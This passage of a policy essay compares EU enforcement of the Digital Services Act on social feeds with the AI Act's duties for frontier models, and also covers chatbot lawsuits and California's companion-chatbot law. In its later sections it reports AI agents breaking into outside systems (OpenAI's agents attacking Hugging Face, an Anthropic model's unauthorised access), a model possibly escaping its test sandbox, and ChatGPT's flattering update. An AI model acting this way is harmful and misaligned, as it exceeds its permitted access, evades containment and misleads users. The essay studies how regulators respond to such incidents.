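Most of these are process rules. Legislators could adopt them without first deciding how much harm feeds do, which was sensible since the evidence on teenagers is still poor. But the Commission then has to decide whether each company's assessment is good enough.

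### Three fines, and slower cases about feeds

By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies a total of €870 million. The dates come from the European Commission's own list of its actions:

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months | Misleading checkmarks, advert archive, researchers' access |
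| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months | Illegal products |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months | Illegal products |

None of these cases is mainly about how a social feed ranks posts. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X kept the look of Twitter's old badge for verified accounts while selling it to anonymous subscribers. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Ranking is part of the case only because X also placed subscribers' replies more prominently. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the Commission faulted AliExpress for not properly considering how its recommendations and adverts could make illegal goods more visible.

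The European Commission has been slower with feeds. It opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary finding, which it describes in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It believes Meta did not adequately assess the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

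On 6 November 2026 the Commission made a more specific preliminary finding, that the algorithm behind TikTok's main feed gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Someone who repeatedly watches videos about weight loss will get more of them, and TikTok's "not interested" button may not change that. One remedy the Commission proposes is to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations.

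That would regulate which proxy a company may optimise, which goes further than requiring it to assess risk. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter gives this some support, since users wanted different posts from the ones the engagement ranking chose. But the experiment covered adults and politics, while the Commission is concerned with vulnerable users and mental health. The Commission has seen Meta's internal data, so it may know more about Meta's effects on teenagers than published surveys show, but outsiders can't yet judge whether it does. The companies still have a right to reply, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable.

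The secrecy continued even after the Commission fined X. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) writes that a group he works with asked for the full decision. The Commission refused, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. The US House of Representatives released the document instead, as part of its campaign against European regulation. The Commission has since added a link to the decision to its list of actions.

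Enforcement can be fast when the Commission threatens to act before it has finished investigating. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. The DSA requires a large platform to assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them, and the Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and in August it made binding commitments. Withdrawing the rewards was easier than changing the main feed would be, because TikTok could do it without redesigning the rest of its service.

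### How the AI Act's duties compare

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It puts the strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market got extra time. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published that July, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

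| | DSA, largest services | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | Models trained with very large amounts of computing |
| Disclosure | Main ranking criteria, for users | Technical documents for authorities and for firms building on the model; a public summary of training content |
| Risk | Assess at least yearly and reduce | Assess and reduce |
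| Checking | Independent audit every year | Evaluations and adversarial tests by the developer; the Commission can do its own |
| Choice for users | A version without profiling | None |
| Outside researchers | A right to request data | No equivalent right |
| Accidents | No general duty to report them | Document and report serious incidents |
| Security | No specific duty | Protect the model and its hardware from attack |
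| Largest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3%, or €15 million if that is higher |

The two laws match most closely in the duty to identify and reduce systemic risks. Under both, the company assesses the risks first, and the Commission can challenge its assessment. This suits a frontier model because the developer usually knows most about it. It also has the same weakness as the company thresholds, since a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to judge the risk low.

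The duties to report accidents and protect the model address dangers that feeds hardly pose. Someone who stole a frontier model could run it elsewhere and remove its safeguards, whereas a thief would have little use for TikTok's ranking model without TikTok's users and videos. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, also makes more sense for software that acts on instructions than for software that sorts videos.

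Of the rules for feeds, those allowing outside scrutiny carried over least well to AI. Under the DSA, a feed's users and independent researchers can challenge the company, while the AI Act relies mainly on officials and the developer's own tests. Detailed access to a frontier model could help someone steal or misuse it. That risk is a reason to choose researchers carefully and make them work on secure machines, as the first embedded assessors at OpenAI do by agreement, but it doesn't explain why qualified researchers have no legal right to apply for access.

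Banks and drug companies had to assess risks long before either law, so similar duties don't prove that the AI Act's drafters copied the DSA. But the drafters did connect the two laws in a recital, a passage that guides the Act's interpretation. Under that recital, a model built into one of the largest platforms or search engines is normally presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if it follows the DSA's rules on managing risk. The presumption ends if the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. The Code's safety chapter is closer to the voluntary company frameworks than to the DSA, because developers who follow it write their own plans for assessing and handling dangerous capabilities.

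Fabbri found a better-documented case of borrowing, in which the Commission drew on an older field, competition law. It addressed the X fine to four parties, including Elon Musk and the AI company's holding company, which owned X. It justified this with decisions in which courts presumed that a parent company controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. The same reasoning could be useful against an AI developer that kept its riskiest work in a subsidiary, and regulators could apply it without knowing how the AI works.

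### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission has also applied the platform law directly to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

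OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that the DSA took effect, so few legislators could have had it in mind when they wrote the law. They had defined a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT fitted that definition once it could search the web. This is good evidence against the strong form of the information argument as applied to law, because a definition based on what a service does was enough to cover ChatGPT.

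The definition also leaves a gap. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT to talk to the model, often without a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but has not clearly said how the service's parts differ in law. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search.

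The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering shows why the scope of the designation matters. ChatGPT could praise a café serving soggy cereal without searching the web. If chat counts as a related system, OpenAI will have to look for effects on users' mental well-being, and an auditor could ask what the company does when users like an update that its own testers distrust. If chat falls outside the designation, the law may apply strictly to how ChatGPT cites a newspaper but hardly at all to how it answers someone in a crisis. Even if chat is covered, the duties begin 21 months after the update.

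Researcher access may be more useful than the yearly report. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how AlgorithmWatch, whose criticism of longtermism Loi and colleagues set out, is using its rights under the DSA to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. From January, vetted researchers can make similar requests to OpenAI. They could ask for evidence that outsiders lacked in 2025, such as how the company weighs user approval, although OpenAI could argue that this is unrelated to search.

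Platforms have resisted such access before. The X fine was partly about researchers' access to public data, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were also failing to give researchers adequate access, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. Experience with feeds suggests OpenAI's researchers and lawyers will argue over what the right of access means, and outsiders may wait a long time for their first useful data.

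Other DSA duties will need interpretation before they make sense for a chatbot. A feed without profiling can show recent posts. For ChatGPT, the nearest equivalent may be to search without using the memory of earlier conversations. That would make answers less personal, but it wouldn't stop a model from flattering everyone. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the DSA's duties do not fully match those of the AI Act, so OpenAI may have to assess one product twice, under different definitions of risk.

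### The first uses of the AI Act

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information before the end of the month.

One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Within weeks of gaining its powers, a single office was asking about both possible catastrophes and writers' and artists' copyright. Its staff still have to divide their time between the two subjects, but neither needed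 a separate law.

The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, mentions OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission's AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Because the law was already in place, officials could demand records of the attack without anyone needing to have predicted it.

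In September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it would do much less about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

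It is less clear whether the law covers the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

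Even if the official is right, the law would apply to a dangerous test only after a model escaped. If a developer ran 100 such tests and one model escaped, the developer would have had no duty under these rules to contain the other 99. Officials could punish the escape, and fear of a fine might make the developer more careful, but officials could not require a better sandbox beforehand.

Platform law offers little help here because it developed around services with users. A feed can't make anyone anxious until people use it, so a law that applies from 45 million users misses only the harm done before a feed reaches that size. A frontier model can do damage with no users at all, which may be the most important difference for regulators. The AI Act partly accounts for this by measuring the computing used in training, which a developer knows before release, but the enforcement the official described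 is still tied to the market.

### Suing over the design

A 1996 federal law, usually called Section 230, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. American plaintiffs therefore argue that the product itself has a defective design. Infinite scroll, for example, was created by the platform rather than by a user's post, so they can challenge it without suing over anything a user posted. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted this kind of distinction in a case about Snapchat, which had a filter showing how fast a user was travelling. Parents said the filter encouraged the speeding that killed their sons, and the court allowed them to sue over the design.

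In a design claim, the plaintiff usually has to show that the company could have made the product safer and that the defect caused the injury. Juries heard such arguments about young users in the social media trials of 2026. Causation is hard to prove in court for the same reasons that research on teenagers is inconclusive. But a jury can use one plaintiff's medical records and messages to decide her case, and does not have to estimate an average effect for all teenagers.

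Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The theory fits chatbots better in some ways. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so it is harder to blame another user for them, and investigators can read the whole conversation. The company may argue that the words are protected speech, as Character.AI did when a mother sued it over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this defence at an early stage and let most of her case continue. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

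Courts can apply this theory to machines nobody has foreseen, since product liability has long covered new kinds of goods. But someone normally has to be injured before a lawsuit can begin. The threat of damages may persuade companies to test more, but a catastrophe may cause more harm than a company can pay for or a court can trace. Negligence law may also cover accidents during testing, because it doesn't generally depend on whether a company has released a product. A victim of an escaped agent may therefore be able to sue over conduct that the EU's market rules don't clearly cover.

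California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, sets rules for companion chatbots that apply before anyone sues. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

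The procedure for suicidal users is specific to chatbots, but the reminders are borrowed from social media, and there is some reason to doubt that they work. In a preliminary finding, the Commission said that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools and that the tools did not meaningfully reduce use. A lonely teenager may dismiss a chatbot's reminder just as easily. A reminder to stop talking also does not correct what the chatbot has been saying, which was the main concern in the worst cases Hill and Valentino-DeVries described.

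### Whether rules can keep up

People often cite feeds as an example of late regulation. The first DSA fine came three years after the law entered into force, and many more years after companies began ranking posts by engagement. In October 2025, with the Commission still undecided on the X case, Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights told EUobserver that users needed protection now, "not in a year or two or three from now". Similarly, the Commission opened its case on how Meta handles reports of illegal content in 2024 but accepted commitments from the company only in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

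The same pace would be a serious problem for frontier models. Almost 26 months passed between the Commission's first formal request to X and its fine. At that pace, the requests of August 2026 would lead to a penalty in October 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in half that time, so the decision might concern models it had replaced long before. The Commission could move faster if the evidence is simpler or the danger more obvious, as it did with TikTok Lite. It can also ask for safeguards before it imposes a fine.

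Most of the delay came from investigating companies and giving them a chance to respond, which would have taken just as long if the legislature had waited. Waiting would have added the years needed to pass the law. The dates therefore suggest that slow enforcement is not a reason to write rules later, though people could take it as support for the weak form of the information argument, on the ground that rules written early will be out of date by the time anyone enforces them. Because the AI Act already existed, the Commission could send formal questions about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It took almost six months after the first DSA designations to send X its first request.

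Rules drafted early can also fail to anticipate later cases. The legislators who wrote the DSA did not foresee that a chatbot would be partly a search engine, and the AI Act is tied to placing AI on the market, which left room for lawyers to dispute whether it covers a test. Courts and officials can stretch old definitions to some extent, but changing the text may take years and gives companies another chance to weaken it. A duty to contain dangerous tests and report escapes would be easier to apply if it began when a developer trains or tests a model, before there is a product or a user.
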